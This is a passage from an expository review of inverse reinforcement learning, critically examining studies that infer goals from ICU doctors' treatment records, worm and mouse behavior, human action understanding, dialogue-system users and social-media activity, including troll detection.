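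The largest weight is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues describe it as a penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, but their printed formula adds it to the reward. Their results suggest the program did the same. They tried three sets of random weights, all of which gave more weight to keeping a patient off the ventilator than to keeping one on it. The resulting policies matched fewer than half of the doctors' ventilator decisions, while the policies from the inferred weights and from equal weights matched over 99%. If the printed formula is the one they ran, the inferred reward favors keeping patients on the ventilator, the opposite of their conclusion.

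Even the match of over 99% is not very impressive, because a rule that always left the ventilator as it was would probably score about as well. An average test stay had about 1,060 ten-minute steps, and doctors presumably switched the ventilator on or off at only a few of them.

### Mistakes, or facts missing from the record

Doctors sometimes treat similar patients differently. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) treated large departures from the consensus as signs of poor decisions. The researchers applied maximum entropy IRL to the records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They then scored each patient's treatment by how far it fell short of the best option under the inferred reward, removed the worst-scoring half and inferred the reward again. This method judges doctors by what their colleagues do rather than by outcomes,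 which also depend on how sick their patients are.

For low blood pressure, the states with the highest rewards looked fairly healthy. The sepsis rewards are harder to believe. They changed a great deal between the two rounds every time the researchers repeated the procedure. In the final round, patients in the 25 highest-rewarded states were breathing pure oxygen (ordinary air is 21% oxygen), which is a sign that they were very sick and hardly a goal of treatment.

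In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the earlier study, start from the opposite assumption, that the doctors chose well but the records may lack information they used. Suppose doctors correctly give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the records leave out blood pressure. Ordinary IRL would infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

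One method infers a single reward for all patients and keeps it fixed. It then finds the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the doctors' choices look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the records may lack much of what the doctors knew. In a cancer simulator, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more information, as they should if they reflect missing information.

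Ordinary IRL matched 63% of the doctors' actions in real records of treatment for low blood pressure when it used all 14 clinical measurements, and 55% when it used only the time. The adjustments raised both figures to about 90%, but they had to be more than twice as large when the algorithm used only the time. The algorithm fits the adjustments to the same decisions they are meant to explain, so the 90% figure doesn't test how well it predicts.

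Bovenzi and colleagues' method could discard a treatment that a doctor chose because of something noticed at the bedside, while Benac and colleagues' method could treat a doctor's mistake as justified. Researchers cannot tell from the records alone which happened, so they would have to ask the doctors or record more of what doctors see. The problem also arises outside medicine. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows with a driving example that IRL can fail when an unrecorded fact, such as the car ahead slowing down, affects both the driver's action and its result.

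### Treatments that look harmful

Doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. Suppose a hospital has 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients:

| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who got the drug | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Patients who did not | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 10 | 8 | 18 |

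The drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% among the severely ill and from 10% to 5% among the mildly ill. But if the records do not include severity, the drug seems to nearly double the risk of death. An IRL algorithm could then infer that doctors who keep choosing it give survival a low or even negative weight. In a review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) describes this as the core problem in learning from intensive care records, which capture only part of why the sickest patients receive different treatments.

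Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, try to correct for it. They train a network to predict how each possible treatment would change a patient's condition, and adjust for the way the patient's history influenced the doctor's choice. The reward is a weighted sum of these predictions. For a cancer patient, it could be:

reward = w₁ × predicted tumor size + w₂ × predicted side effects

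Both weights should be negative, and a doctor for whom w₁ is larger in size treats more aggressively.

Bica and colleagues applied the method to 6,631 intensive care patients who received antibiotics. Temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. The resulting policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 77.5% for the best of the other IRL methods they tried. However, the correction works only if the records contain everything that affected both the treatment and its outcome, and nobody can check this from the records alone.

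Bica and colleagues point out that these weights agree with medical guidelines. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the weights reflect doctors' goals. A hospital may have a rule to start antibiotics when a patient has a fever and stop when the fever is gone. Doctors who follow it would produce similar records whether they wanted to lower the patient's temperature or only used it as a sign of infection. The difference matters because a system that recommends treatments based on the inferred reward could score well by bringing down the fever without treating the infection.

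### Checking a reward without experiments

In a simulator, researchers can choose the true reward and check whether the algorithm recovers it. Bica and colleagues simulated a doctor with weights of −0.3 on tumor size and −0.7 on side effects, and their method came closer to these values than the alternatives did. But simulated patients have only the properties the researchers programmed, so this test cannot show what is missing from real records.

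There is no accurate simulator for intensive care patients. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) uses a substitute built from the records of 16,502 patients. The substitute predicts a treatment's effect by looking up what happened to similar patients who received it. This works only for treatments that doctors have often given to such patients, so the researchers started from a policy that imitated the doctors and tried to stay close to it.

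The researchers also designed the reward so that a doctor could read it. Intensive care doctors had said they think in ranges, such as acceptable or worrying blood pressure, so the reward gives a number to each combination of low, medium and high values of five measurements. A practicing intensive care doctor reviewed the result and agreed with the highest and lowest rewards, which favored good blood pressure and urine output. Some of the rewards in between made less sense, occasionally putting creatinine, a sign of kidney function, ahead of blood pressure, although the treatments can do little to change creatinine. The order of these middle rewards also varied when the researchers reran the algorithm.

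A doctor who reviews an inferred reward can catch one that looks absurd, but not one that is plausible but wrong. The reviewer here expected colleagues to care about blood pressure, and would probably have approved a reward that gave it weight even if those colleagues were acting out of habit.

Most of the studies also measure how often a policy matches the recorded actions. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's direct imitation network matched 73.7% of the doctors' choices among 25 combinations of doses. A policy based on an unrestricted inferred reward matched 71.1%, and one based on the readable reward matched 64.4%. The match rate is therefore weak evidence for an inferred reward, since a network without one can match more often. Copying the doctors' mistakes also raises the match rate.

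Estimated outcomes are supposed to show whether a policy would do better than the doctors. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used rules from clinical experts to identify clearly poor treatments. It then trained good, mixed and poor policies and inferred a reward that ranks them in that order. The policy learned from this reward would have an estimated sepsis mortality of 11.9%, compared with 21.4% for the doctors.

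No patient was treated using this policy. The researchers estimated its value mainly from recorded decisions that matched it, then checked how many recorded patients with a similar estimated value had died. The estimate rested on the equivalent of 860 of the 37,915 decisions in the test records. Such losses are hard to avoid because three days of care contain 18 four-hour decisions, and a policy with an even chance of agreeing with the doctor on each one would match all 18 in only about one in 262,000 stays. Perera and colleagues reduced the problem by also using parts of stays, but the estimate can still be biased by differences in severity that the records don't capture.

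### What has reached patients, and what teams use instead

None of these studies reports that an inferred reward guided anyone's care. All of them use recorded data, some with simulations added. Zhao's review finds that research on reinforcement learning in healthcare is mostly retrospective. It recommends intermediate steps before a controlled trial, such as a silent trial, in which software makes recommendations for current patients but the doctors do not see them. The review does not cover IRL separately, so it does not rule out a small IRL trial at some hospital.

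Teams that build treatment recommenders usually write the reward by hand. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, the reward penalizes emergency visits and hospital stays, and a separate rule blocks unsuitable interventions. Zhao favors such blocks for serious dangers, because other rewards may outweigh even a large penalty. A handwritten reward that favors short stays can encourage doctors to discharge patients too early. Yu and Huang (2023) combined IRL with expert knowledge in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, building known causes of death and indicators from treatment guidelines into an inferred reward.

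Another option is to learn the reward from patients' outcomes instead of doctors' choices. In *Learning a Continuous Sepsis Severity Score Without Hour-by-Hour Supervision*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted an IRL algorithm to rank the stays of survivors above those of patients who died. The algorithm uses this ranking to learn a score for how sick a patient is at each hour. The score separated survivors from non-survivors about as well as networks trained directly to predict death, but it did not transfer well between hospitals. When models from Boston and Georgia scored the same patient over time, their scores typically correlated at 0.54 to 0.59, compared with at least 0.90 for models from the same hospital.

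Teams that only need to reproduce good care can model doctors' decisions directly. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) warns that even the records of surviving patients contain late or inconsistent treatment, so some recent imitation methods give more weight to the better decisions.

Preferences can also come from sources other than treatment choices. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses written accounts of care to compare courses of treatment, and *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* uses simulation to test an approach based on people's stated preferences. These methods need not assume that doctors' past actions were nearly optimal. But as Zhao notes, someone still has to decide which goals should count, and doctors, patients and hospital managers may disagree.

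## Explaining animal and human behavior in science

Biologists and psychologists often want the inferred reward only as a hypothesis about what an animal or a person is pursuing, whereas researchers who infer doctors' priorities usually hope to use them in software that recommends treatments. Errors are less dangerous when no machine acts on the reward, but they are also harder to notice. An error in a route planner's reward sends drivers down the wrong street, while a wrong account of a worm's goals can go unnoticed in the literature for years.

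The ambiguity of IRL also matters more, because a scientist wants to know which of the many rewards that fit is the animal's own.

### How worms find a familiar temperature

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimeter long. Worms that have lived at one temperature with plenty of food later head for that temperature, while worms that starved there avoid it. Biologists knew this, but not how the worms find or avoid a temperature when they cannot know where the warm and cold places are.

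In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues kept worms at 20°C, then put 80 to 150 at a time on a 14-centimeter plate that was warmer at one end. They used three temperature ranges, centered on 17, 20 and 23°C, so that some worms had to move toward warmth to reach 20°C and others toward cold. A camera tracked the worms for an hour, which let the researchers determine the temperature each worm experienced from moment to moment.

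In the model, a worm's state consisted of two numbers, the temperature and how fast it was changing. The state did not include the worm's position on the plate, because the worm cannot sense its position.

A moving worm tends to keep going the same way, so not every movement reflects a goal. The model therefore starts with what a worm would do without steering and adjusts those probabilities by the value of each possible next state:

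P(next state) ∝ P(next state without steering) × exp(value of the next state)

The value of a state is the total reward the worm can expect from that state on, minus a penalty for steering. Suppose a worm that doesn't steer would keep warming up 60% of the time and start cooling 40% of the time. If exp(value) is three times as high for warming as for cooling, the odds of warming rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the worm keeps warming up 82% of the time.

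With this model, the algorithm can fit the values directly to the recorded movements and then calculate the reward from those values, which avoids the repeated planning used in most IRL. Some states were rare in the recordings, so Yamaguchi and colleagues also penalized large differences in value between neighboring states. In a test on simulated data with known values, the penalty reduced the error by 88%.

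For fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20°C, which is where they gather. Below 20°C they favored warming up, and above it they favored cooling down. They seem to use both the temperature and its rate of change, a strategy Yamaguchi and colleagues call directed migration. The worms also tended to stay at whatever temperature they were already at, a habit known from earlier experiments.

Starved worms kept that habit but showed no directed migration, and 20°C had a lower value for them than the temperatures around it. The researchers also tested worms that lacked one of three types of sensory neuron:

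| Worms | Where they went | Directed migration |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Toward 20°C | Yes |
| Without ASI neurons | Toward 20°C | Yes |
| Without AWC neurons | Toward 20°C | Yes |
| Without AFD neurons | Toward the cold | No |
| Starved | Away from 20°C, avoiding the warm end | No |

The AFD result is the best evidence in the study because it draws on evidence from outside the model. Earlier recordings had shown that AFD neurons respond to the rate at which temperature changes. If fed worms steer by that rate, losing these neurons should stop directed migration, and it did. AWC neurons also sense temperature changes, but worms without them still migrated directionally, so losing just any temperature-sensing neuron is not enough to stop directed migration.

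The statistical checks are less demanding. The model with both numbers predicted held-out movements better than the one with temperature alone, and simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered around 20°C. The researchers also shuffled the recordings 1,000 times and found that chance was very unlikely to produce such clear patterns, but this only rules out the possibility that the worms wander with no strategy. The method also failed to explain sharp turns, which made up a small part of the data.

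*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) also uses a cost for steering to study animals that move in groups.

### Mice whose goals change

The worm model assumes that the reward stays the same throughout a recording, which is unrealistic for a mouse that may be thirsty one minute and curious the next. Rosenberg and colleagues recorded two groups of ten mice over seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One group was short of water and could drink at a port deep in the maze, at most once every 90 seconds. The other was not short of water, and its maze had no port.

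Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model a mouse's reward as a mixture of a few maps:

reward at time t = w₁(t) × map₁ + w₂(t) × map₂ + …

Each map gives every location a fixed reward, and the maps' weights change gradually over time. For a 20-second trip, a separate reward for every location at every second would take 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights take 294.

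Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others, and fitted the model to 80% of them. For the thirsty mice, they found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, which led home. The water map had more weight at the start of a trip, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The other mice had a home map and an "explore" map, which had rewards at many places in the maze and a very low one at the entrance.

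The model predicted the remaining trips much better than maximum entropy IRL with a single fixed reward. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose its settings based on how well it predicted held-out trips.

Ashwood and colleagues explain the shift from water to home by satiation and fatigue. But six seconds is a short time to get tired, and because the port gives no more water for a while after a drink, a mouse that remembers its last drink would behave the same way even if still thirsty. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses the same data and labels the inferred goals "thirsty," "tired" and "exploring," but these labels are interpretations of the routes rather than measurements of thirst or tiredness.

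*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added a simple form of memory. Its model assumes a mouse is always in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward. The chance of switching modes depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on its previous location as well as its current one. The algorithm alternates between estimating which mode the mouse was in at each moment and fitting the rewards to those estimates.

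Ke and colleagues also avoided selecting similar trips. They cut the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, compared with about 20 steps per trip in the earlier studies, and fitted the model to 80% of the stretches. They did not give the algorithm the location of the port or the entrance. The model worked best with three modes, which they named water, home and explore.

The effect of memory was clearest at the port in explore mode. On a scale from 0 to 1, arriving there from elsewhere had a reward of 0.7. For a mouse already at the port, leaving had a reward of 1.0 and staying only 0.4. This makes sense if the port has just run dry. A reward that depends only on the current location could not represent this pattern.

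Both kinds of memory improved predictions of the held-out stretches. Remembering three or four locations improved the predictions further but hardly changed the inferred modes. Like Ashwood and colleagues, the researchers held out parts of the recordings rather than whole mice or a different maze, so the scores don't measure how well the goals would predict a new animal's behavior.

### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

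Brain recordings offer a check on inferred rewards that does not depend on behavior. Ke and colleagues applied their method to recordings of mice wandering around an empty arena, in which other researchers had also measured dopamine in part of the brain. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that carries signals related to reward. The states were nine types of behavior, such as sniffing, grooming and pausing, and an action was the choice of what to do next.

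The inferred rewards correlated with dopamine at 0.40 and 0.48 in two of the five modes, which the researchers highlight as relatively high. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 for mice in the same experiment. A correlation of 0.48 explains 23% of the variation in dopamine and one of 0.3 explains 9%, so most of it remains unexplained. Even a perfectly inferred reward might not match dopamine closely, because many dopamine neurons seem to signal how much better or worse a reward is than expected, not the reward itself.

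On the arena data, all four versions of Ke and colleagues' method predicted held-out behavior better than two standard models that imitate choices directly, without inferring a reward. Including the previous behavior as an input made predictions worse, possibly because the researchers had dropped rare behaviors and merged repeated ones, which left uneven gaps in time.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) extends this line of work to continuous movement. Its method breaks behavior into recurring patterns and can then recover a changing reward from them.

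### Seabirds in the field

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot control what an animal encounters, and their records often have gaps because a device fails or the animal moves out of sight. In *Can AI predict animal movements?*, Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2018) used IRL to fill these gaps. They inferred a reward from the recorded parts of shearwaters' journeys, then used it to predict the missing parts. According to Ke and colleagues, the study identified features of the environment that the birds preferred and found that males and females favored different migration routes. Suzuki, Hirakawa and colleagues fitted GPS loggers to black-tailed gulls and used IRL to study what affects the birds' foraging routes.

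An inferred reward can accurately predict a missing stretch of an animal's journey without explaining why the animal took that route. If male and female shearwaters fly over different areas of the sea, they may prefer different conditions, or they may know about different feeding grounds. Either explanation could lead to the same prediction for the missing stretch.

### How people read each other's goals

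People constantly infer what others want from how they act, and psychologists have modeled this with a form of IRL. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that we expect others to plan more or less rationally, given their goals and beliefs, and that we use Bayes' rule to work backward from their actions to what they want, as with the driver heading for the hospital or the airport.

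Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer others' goals by assuming that others are roughly rational. People watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where each figure was going. The best versions of a model built on this assumption correlated strongly with their judgments. The result supports the idea that people make the assumption, but it cannot show that the assumption leads them to the right answer, because an animated figure has no goal of its own.

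### Inferring mistaken beliefs

People and animals often act on mistaken beliefs, and standard IRL can wrongly attribute the resulting behavior to preferences. In 2020 Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues published a version of inverse rational control, which Ashwood and colleagues describe as jointly estimating an animal's subjective reward and the parameters that govern how its beliefs change. The method assumes that the animal cannot see the full state of the world and plans based on its beliefs.

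For example, suppose someone walks in the dark toward a target 10 meters away and stops after 8 meters. Perhaps this person is satisfied with getting within two meters, or perhaps they want to reach the target but overestimate their walking speed by 25%. Other distances can separate the two:

| Distance to the target | Satisfied within two meters | Overestimates speed by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | Stops at 3 m | Stops at 4 m |
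| 10 m | Stops at 8 m | Stops at 8 m |
| 20 m | Stops at 18 m | Stops at 16 m |

This works only because we allowed just two simple explanations. If the walker's error could change with distance in any way, it could explain every stopping point. Forming accurate beliefs also takes effort. *Frugal inference for control* models an agent that weighs the effort of processing information against the benefit of acting on it, so a rough belief may be a sensible way to save effort rather than a mistake.

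### Tactics in table tennis

Table tennis players have an obvious main goal, but which tactics help them achieve it is an open question. Muelling, Boularias and colleagues modeled the game as an MDP and inferred rewards for how people return the ball in *Learning Strategy in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014). Their method was model-free, so it did not need a separate model of how the ball and the opponent will respond. *Inverse reinforcement learning for strategy extraction* describes similar work in which a motion capture system recorded players of different skill levels and styles.

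The inferred reward distinguished the expert from players with other skill levels and styles. This could help a coach identify what the expert does differently, but players with different inferred rewards may still have the same aims. A beginner who always returns the ball to the middle of the table may want to hit the corners but lack the accuracy.

### Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from errors

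Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem affects every attempt to infer a reward from behavior. They divide the explanation of behavior into a reward and a planner. Their planner is broader than a route-finding algorithm and includes all of an agent's biases, false beliefs and miscalculations. An observer sees only the policy that the two produce together:

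planner(reward) = policy

For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. A thirsty mouse's trip to the water port could therefore have any of these explanations:

| What the mouse wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Water | Picks the best actions |
| To avoid water | Picks the worst actions |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the reward |
| To take each of these actions for its own sake | Considers only the next action |

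All four explanations predict exactly the same behavior. Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation in such cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity does not identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. The second explanation reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner in the first, which takes very little extra code. The last two can be built directly from the policy and are among the shortest possible.

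A realistic explanation, with a plausible goal and plausible mistakes, is probably longer because it has to specify when the agent errs and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it. The results also depend on the programming language, and apply to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

This ambiguity is more serious than the one about the driver's minutes and turns. There, a change in the roads revealed the weights because we assumed a particular kind of planner, but a similar change might not reveal them if the planner is unknown. If someone moved the port, a mouse that dislikes water and always picks the worst actions would still walk to it.

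Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can confuse an animal's consistent errors with its preferences. Worms without AFD neurons moved toward the cold, and the model gave colder states higher values. Losing the neurons may have made the worms prefer the cold, or they may no longer have been able to tell when they were moving away from 20°C. Yamaguchi and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, but the inferred values fit both. Maximum entropy IRL allows for random errors but not consistent ones, so if a mouse always takes the same wrong turn, the algorithm will infer a preference for that turn.

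This objection does not apply to some findings. For example, the finding that fed worms respond to the rate of temperature change is about what information guides their movements, so it holds regardless of what the worms want.

### Experiments and assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Researchers can intervene in ways that should affect goals and planning differently. Starving an animal should mainly change what it wants, while disabling a sense should mainly change what it knows. The separation is not guaranteed, since starved worms also steered differently. Changing one thing at a time also helps. The two groups of mice differed in thirst and in whether the maze had a water port, so comparing them cannot show what thirst alone does to the inferred reward. Giving both groups a port would have isolated the effect of thirst better.

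Another check is to predict behavior in new conditions. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe infer an animated figure's goal and use it to predict how the figure will act when its surroundings change. Moving the port in the labyrinth would distinguish a mouse that wants water from one that follows a habitual route, at least once the mouse has found the new location. Neither labyrinth study did this. Yamaguchi and colleagues could have fitted their model to two of the temperature ranges and predicted behavior on the third, but they report only tests on held-out parts of their recordings.

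Such tests can rule out habits and specific false beliefs, but they cannot rule out a mouse that wants to avoid water and plans backward. To rule that out, researchers have to make assumptions about how the mouse plans. Ashwood and colleagues list the dependence of their inferred rewards on the maximum entropy model of choice as a limitation. Ke and colleagues assume that the mice acted optimally for their own rewards, and point out that the animals had learned the best path to the water within the first hour. This is useful evidence of competence, but it assumes that a thirsty mouse wants to drink.

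Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they define what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable plan and cannot come from observed behavior alone. Biology supports some of them, since an animal that consistently acted against its need for water would not live long. Biology offers much less guidance about why a mouse explores or why a player chooses one shot over another. A player can explain the choice, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with trivial details such as the order of the questions.

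## Modeling the users of dialogue systems and online platforms

Automated booking lines and social networks record large amounts of user behavior. Researchers have applied IRL to these records to build simulated users, so that developers can train or test a system without real people. They have also used it to summarize what motivates people on a platform, such as votes, replies or the chance to reach a large audience.

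### Simulated callers

A spoken dialogue system, such as a phone service that finds restaurants, has a component that decides what to say next. Developers have often trained this component by reinforcement learning. This typically takes several thousand dialogues, according to *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (El Asri, He and Suleman, 2016). Collecting that many from real callers is expensive, so developers train the system on a simulated caller.

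The simplest user simulators look up what callers usually said after the system's last remark. Agenda-based simulators give the simulated caller a goal and a list of things still to say or ask, and take one or more items off the list at each turn. *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning* (Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues, 2011) proposed treating the caller as a decision maker with an unknown reward, which an IRL algorithm infers from recorded dialogues.

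*Clustering Behaviors Of Spoken Dialogue Systems Users* (Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues, 2012) describes such a model for a system that asks for a restaurant's location, cuisine and price range. The caller's state consists of the system's latest remark, which has 14 possible values, and whether each of the three facts has been not given, given or confirmed. This makes 14 × 3³ = 378 states. The caller has ten actions, such as staying silent, giving all the facts at once, correcting a mistake or hanging up. The transition probabilities depend on the dialogue system, because it determines what the caller hears next.

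An inferred reward could therefore help predict how callers will respond when the system changes. Suppose callers want as few turns as possible. They can give the three facts one at a time, which takes three turns, or all at once, which takes one turn but forces them to start over one at a time if the system mishears. If it mishears 80% of the time, giving everything at once takes 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 turns on average, so callers give the facts one at a time. If a new system mishears only 20% of the time, the average falls to 1.6 turns and callers should switch. A simulator that copies callers' old habits would miss the switch. The prediction assumes that callers notice the improvement.

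In a 2012 study, Chandramohan and colleagues sorted callers into types without inferring a reward. They borrowed the feature totals from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which reduce dialogues of any length to comparable lists of numbers. They first simulated 3,000 dialogues, 1,544 by experts who usually gave all the facts at once and 1,456 by novices who usually waited for questions. Their method divided the dialogues into groups of 1,549 and 1,451, and the average behavior in each group closely matched that of one type of caller.

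They then applied the method to 480 dialogues between people and a larger restaurant system, and found four groups. On a scale where 1 means identical, the dialogues' average similarity to the center of their group was between 0.55 and 0.70, compared with 0.40 for all dialogues together. Some increase is inevitable because the algorithm groups similar dialogues. The researchers did not describe how the four kinds of caller differed, leaving that to future work. *Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* returns to IRL and uses it to build a separate simulator for each type of user.

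### Judging a simulated caller

Pietquin and Hastie found in their survey of this field that researchers had no commonly adopted measure of a good simulated user. El Asri and colleagues measured how well a simulator predicted the next thing real callers did, using an F-score, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of the callers' actions that it predicted. A perfect score is 1. They trained two neural networks to predict these actions directly and compared them with older methods:

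| Simulator | Same dialogue systems as in training | Different system, same task | Wider task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the last remark | 0.20 | 0.09 | not tested |
| Agenda-based | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Network that chooses from a list of responses | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Network that builds a response step by step | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The networks did best, but every simulator lost accuracy when the dialogue system changed. An inferred reward ought to help in this situation. El Asri and colleagues list the 2011 IRL simulator among earlier approaches but left it out of the comparison, so the results do not show whether it would have lost less accuracy.

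Predicting recorded actions is also only an indirect test of a simulator, because a caller can reasonably respond in several ways. A more useful test is to train a dialogue system on the simulator and then let people use the system. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) reports such a test for a simulator that learned to write whole sentences by training on recorded dialogues.

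### What keeps people posting

Researchers who apply inverse reinforcement learning to social platforms have mostly wanted to learn the reward itself. In *The Effects of Feedback on Human Behavior in Social Media*, Das and Lavoie (2014) studied how votes and replies affect where people post on Reddit, a site divided into communities called subreddits. They collected 174,783 contributions by 1,696 users to 7,037 subreddits.

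Their users do not plan ahead, unlike those in most IRL models. Each user has a propensity to post in each subreddit, and chooses among subreddits in proportion to these numbers. After every contribution, the model does three things:

1. Shrink all the propensities slightly, so that older experiences count for less.
2. Calculate a reward from the contribution's votes, its replies and a fixed amount for its type, such as a new post or a reply to a comment.
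3. Add most of the reward to the subreddit where the user posted, and spread the rest according to the user's initial interests.

Suppose a user has a propensity of 6 for cycling and 4 for cooking, and so posts about cooking 40% of the time. A cooking post earns a reward of 3. Suppose also that propensities shrink by 10%, and that a third of the reward is split according to the user's initial interests, which are also 60% cycling and 40% cooking, while the rest goes to cooking. Cycling then becomes 5.4 + 0.6 = 6 and cooking becomes 3.6 + 2 + 0.4 = 6, so the user will now post about cooking half the time.

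Das and Lavoie fitted the reward weights and the other parameters to the data and tested the model on each user's last seven contributions. It predicted the choice of subreddit better than every alternative they tried. The next best method combined a user's 25 most recent contributions with the overall popularity of each subreddit.

In the inferred reward, votes mattered more than replies, perhaps because a reply can be hostile. The fixed amounts were surprisingly large, which means people tended to return to a subreddit after posting there even if nobody responded. Das and Lavoie point out that posting may strengthen an interest or reveal one that has already grown. The weight on votes has a similar problem, since someone who is growing more interested in cooking may also write better posts about it.

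An experiment can separate these explanations. In a Twitter experiment, researchers had some users' posts shown more often in other people's feeds, which increased the responses those posts received. Users differed considerably in how the extra attention affected their later behavior. Das and Lavoie's model cannot represent such differences because it has one reward function for all users.

They also used the fitted model as a simulator to study how a new community gets started. They gave 100 simulated users a choice of four communities, one of which initially attracted 10% of the posts. Without intervention, its share fell to about 4%. When nine extra participants voted for every new post there for 200 rounds, the community sometimes grew until it could survive without them, sometimes grew and then collapsed, and sometimes never took off.

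### Whether a crowd of viewers has a goal

Most IRL methods assume that people are pursuing some reward and estimate what it is. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, first tested whether any reward could explain the behavior, using data covering 140,000 videos from 2007 to 2015.

The study treated all viewers of a video category, such as gaming or news, as a single decision maker. A video's state was whether it had more than 10,000 views after one day. The group's action, measured a day later, was one of six combinations of few or many comments with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes.

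The theory of rational inattention holds that finding things out takes effort, so people choose how closely to look before they act. A group passes the test if some reward function meets two conditions:

- Given what the group had noticed about a video, no other action would have suited it better.
- The group could not have done better overall by swapping the attention it paid to two categories.

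Ten of the 18 categories passed, and they contained 90% of the videos. But the test is lenient because it allows attention to have almost any cost. When the researchers used a standard measure from information theory for this cost, only two categories passed.

Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on videos that look popular. But a video with more viewers will collect more comments even if each viewer is no more likely to write one. The researchers' own data suggest that viewers become less likely to comment as a video becomes more popular. They found that the number of comments grows with the number of views raised to the power 0.88, so a video with ten times the views has about 7.6 times the comments, or 24% fewer per view.

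The inferred rewards predicted with 83% accuracy whether videos would get few or many comments. By the same formula, a typical video passes 100 comments, the researchers' threshold for "many," at about 13,600 views. A rule that predicted many comments for every video with over 10,000 views would therefore probably also do well, without any theory of what viewers want.

### Telling trolls from ordinary accounts

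An inferred reward can also be useful for tasks that don't require it to be a true account of someone's motives. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) used IRL to identify Twitter accounts that people in Russia ran to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election. The US Congress had published a list of such accounts, which gave the researchers known examples.

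Each account's state describes how others have just responded to it, by retweeting it, by replying to or mentioning it, or not at all. Its possible actions are to write a tweet, retweet someone, reply or do nothing. The researchers ran maximum entropy IRL separately on each of 342 trolls and 1,981 other accounts. They then gave each account's 12 inferred rewards, one for each combination of state and action, to an ordinary classifier.

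The classifier would rate a random troll as more suspicious than a random ordinary account 89.1% of the time (an AUC of 89.1%). Trolls' rewards were higher for writing new tweets, whether or not anyone had responded, while ordinary users' rewards depended more on being retweeted.

These numbers work as features if they tend to differ between the two groups, even if they are not the accounts' true motives. Suppose an employer pays someone for every tweet, and the person finds the work tedious. The account keeps tweeting even when nobody responds, so the algorithm assigns a high reward to tweeting. That is wrong about what the person enjoys, but it still distinguishes the account from one whose owner stops when ignored. Many rewards may fit each account equally well, but this does little harm if the algorithm always chooses among them the same way.

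It is less clear that the classifier needed IRL. Luceri and colleagues compared it with a method that groups accounts by their own actions and ignores how others respond. That method failed to separate the trolls from other accounts, but it had less information than the classifier. A fairer comparison would give the classifier the raw frequency of each of the 12 combinations, but they do not report one.

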